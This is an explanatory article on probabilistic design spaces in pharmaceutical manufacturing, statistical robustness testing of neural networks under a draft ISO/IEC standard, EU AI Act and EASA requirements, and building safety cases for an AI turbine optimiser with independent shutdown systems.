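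An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose using more water to form powder into grains makes tablets less crumbly but slower to dissolve. If w is the scaled amount of water, an average of 90 − 2w percent of the drug dissolves during the test. Friability, the share of its weight a tablet loses when tumbled, averages 1.2 − 0.1w percent. Batches vary independently around these averages, with standard deviations of 2 percentage points for dissolution and 0.1 percentage points for friability. At least 80% of the drug must dissolve, and friability must be at most 1.0%.

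| Water, w | Average dissolution | Average friability | Chance of meeting both specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 86% | 1.00% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 84% | 0.90% | 82% |
| 3.5 | 83% | 0.85% | 87% |
| 4.0 | 82% | 0.80% | 82% |
| 5.0 | 80% | 0.70% | 50% |

Both averages are acceptable from 2 to 5, so the overlap method would allow that whole range. But about one batch in eight fails even at the best setting. A manufacturer that required an 80% chance of success could use only settings from 2.9 to 4.1, and one that required 90% would have no design space. Halving the variation between batches would raise the chance of success to at least 95% for settings from about 2.8 to 4.2.

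The problem can get worse with more settings, because two averages can then reach their limits at the same point. There, 25% of batches pass if the two measures vary independently, 40% if their margins have a correlation of +0.8, and 10% if the correlation is −0.8, but maps of the averages look the same in all three cases.

Peterson's alternative is to calculate

P(x) = the probability that every quality measure meets its specification at operating condition x,

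and to include x in the design space only if P(x) is at least some chosen value. To estimate P(x), the engineer repeats a Monte Carlo robustness test at many operating conditions, drawing model parameters, raw-material properties and batch variation at random.

The parameter draws can come from a Bayesian model or from a parametric bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the engineer fits the model to real experiments, then repeatedly simulates artificial results from the fitted model and refits the model to them, perhaps 10,000 times. The spread of the refitted values represents parameter uncertainty. Peterson cautions that the simplest version of the bootstrap understates this uncertainty, which makes the design space slightly too large.

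He applied the approach to the early development of a drug ingredient, with four settings (temperature, pressure, catalyst loading and reaction time) and four specifications for purity and impurities. Even the best settings had only about a 60% to 70% chance of meeting all four specifications. A later analysis suggested that a larger experiment and 30% less process variation would raise that chance to 95% or more.

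The 60% to 70% figure, like the result of the merged test described earlier, combines batch variation with uncertainty about the model. Peterson also warns that the calculated probability can be too optimistic if some variables are unmeasured or extreme values occur more often than expected.

The FDA's non-binding guidance bases the amount of evidence it recommends on how much product quality depends on the model. Most design-space models count as medium impact because they are not the only check on quality. For these, manufacturers can submit the model's assumptions, a comparison of its predictions with measurements, and an explanation of how other controls compensate for its uncertainty. Models that replace laboratory tests for batch release are high impact, and their developers should validate them on separate data and have a plan for checking them throughout the product's life. *Stage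 8*, guidance from the research centre CMAC, recommends assessing how model uncertainty could affect manufacturing control decisions, and Monte Carlo sampling is a natural way to do this.

### A draft standard for neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, from two international standards bodies, covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, is an overview. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, including the proofs described earlier. Part 3 covers statistical methods. According to ISO/IEC records, members' voting on a draft of Part 3 closed on 28 April 2026, and it was still under development in June 2026.

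The draft of Part 3 from ISO/IEC (2025) would require developers to:

- define the conditions in which the network will operate and the perturbations it should withstand;
- choose and justify the pass mark before testing;
- test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations;
- collect representative data during operation and check the network against the same pass mark, more often where the risk is higher.

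It also recommends justifying the type and size of each perturbation. The input test on the 395 MW turbine would not meet these recommendations, because it had no pass mark and its noise level was a round 1%.

Two of the draft's methods closely resemble the tests in earlier sections. In one, the developer measures the share of test cases that fail. In the other, the developer estimates the probability that the network violates a stated property, using rare-event sampling if necessary, and compares it with a critical probability chosen beforehand. The draft calls statistical tests "not sound", meaning that they can't guarantee that no failures exist, but notes that they can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples.

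Under the draft's rule, a network passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, with no stated allowance for sampling error. If the threshold is 1% and the true failure probability is 1.2%, the network would still pass a 1,000-run test about one time in four. Requiring the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the threshold would reduce this chance to below 5%.

Another method in the draft, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network many times, switching off different units at random each time. The draft treats low variance in the outputs as a sign of robustness. For a learned plant model, low variance has the same limitation as a narrow response interval, because the outputs can be close together and all be wrong.

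### The AI Act and aviation guidance

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that providers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also notes that the Act does not specify how to audit robustness. A provider could therefore use a Monte Carlo test as evidence, but would have to explain why the test's perturbations and pass mark are appropriate.

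As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act classes AI as high risk if it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect equipment or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI system that shuts down an overheating turbine in a power station would probably qualify. An efficiency optimiser is harder to classify because it has no protective role, but a bad recommendation could damage the turbine if nothing else intervened.

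The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including energy supply, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain other EU safety laws.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about what developers should test. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks them to define the operational design domain, check that the trained model is stable throughout that domain, and verify that the model is robust in adverse conditions. Random sampling can support these checks, and methods that derive the domain from operating records can help developers define it. The paper is guidance and does not require Monte Carlo testing.

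### From a test result to a safety case

A test result is useful to a regulator when it supports a specific claim. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that a robustness claim should identify the system, the acceptable behaviour and the conditions. For the turbine example, the claim could be "At this set point, the metal stays below 510 °C in at least 99% of the conditions our perturbation model describes." Tests with fuel-flow noise would not support a claim about a failed sensor.

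A safety case is a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide it into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. If the main claim is that the turbine can safely run at the recommended setting, the Monte Carlo count is evidence for only part of it. The safety case also needs supporting claims such as these:

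| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The learned plant model is accurate at this setting | Energy-balance checks and a controlled plant trial near the setting |
| The perturbation model matches the plant | Records of deviations from set points, sensor calibration, and tests with other plausible correlations |
| The test had enough runs | The number of failures and the upper bound on the failure probability |
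| Monitoring will detect changes in the plant | Coverage of predicted intervals, with agreed triggers for retesting |
| A separate system will stop the turbine if it overheats | Regular shutdown tests, using a temperature sensor that the AI does not use |

Doubt about one supporting claim can matter more than the precision of a test. Suppose the failure probability is 0.3% if the plant model is valid, but reviewers think there is a 5% chance that it isn't. If they conservatively assume that failure is certain when the model is invalid, the overall probability is 0.95 × 0.3% + 5%, or about 5.3%. Ten million more runs would barely change that figure, but a plant trial could reduce it substantially.

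An independent shutdown system limits the harm from such errors. Suppose the metal would exceed 510 °C in 0.62% of operating periods, and the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, the plant overheats without shutting down in about 6 periods per million. Even if the plant model is wrong and the true overheating probability is 8.3%, this rises to only 83 per million.

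A shared fault can remove much of this protection. If 1% of overheating events result from a faulty thermometer that the shutdown system also uses, the system fails in about 1.1% of events, and unchecked overheating becomes 11 times as frequent. The safety case therefore has to show that the shutdown system uses neither the learned model nor the same sensors. Yokogawa's account of the JSR chemical plant does not establish whether the interlocks shared the AI's sensors.

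The safety case also has to stay current. Lee and colleagues note that traditional safety cases assume a fixed design, whereas an outside supplier can update an AI model without the system owner's control. After an update, the Monte Carlo results for an old set point would not change, but an agent like the one in the metal-printing study might recommend different set points or describe their margins differently. The operator can reduce this risk by fixing the model version where the supplier allows it, and by repeating the agent's tests before accepting a new version.
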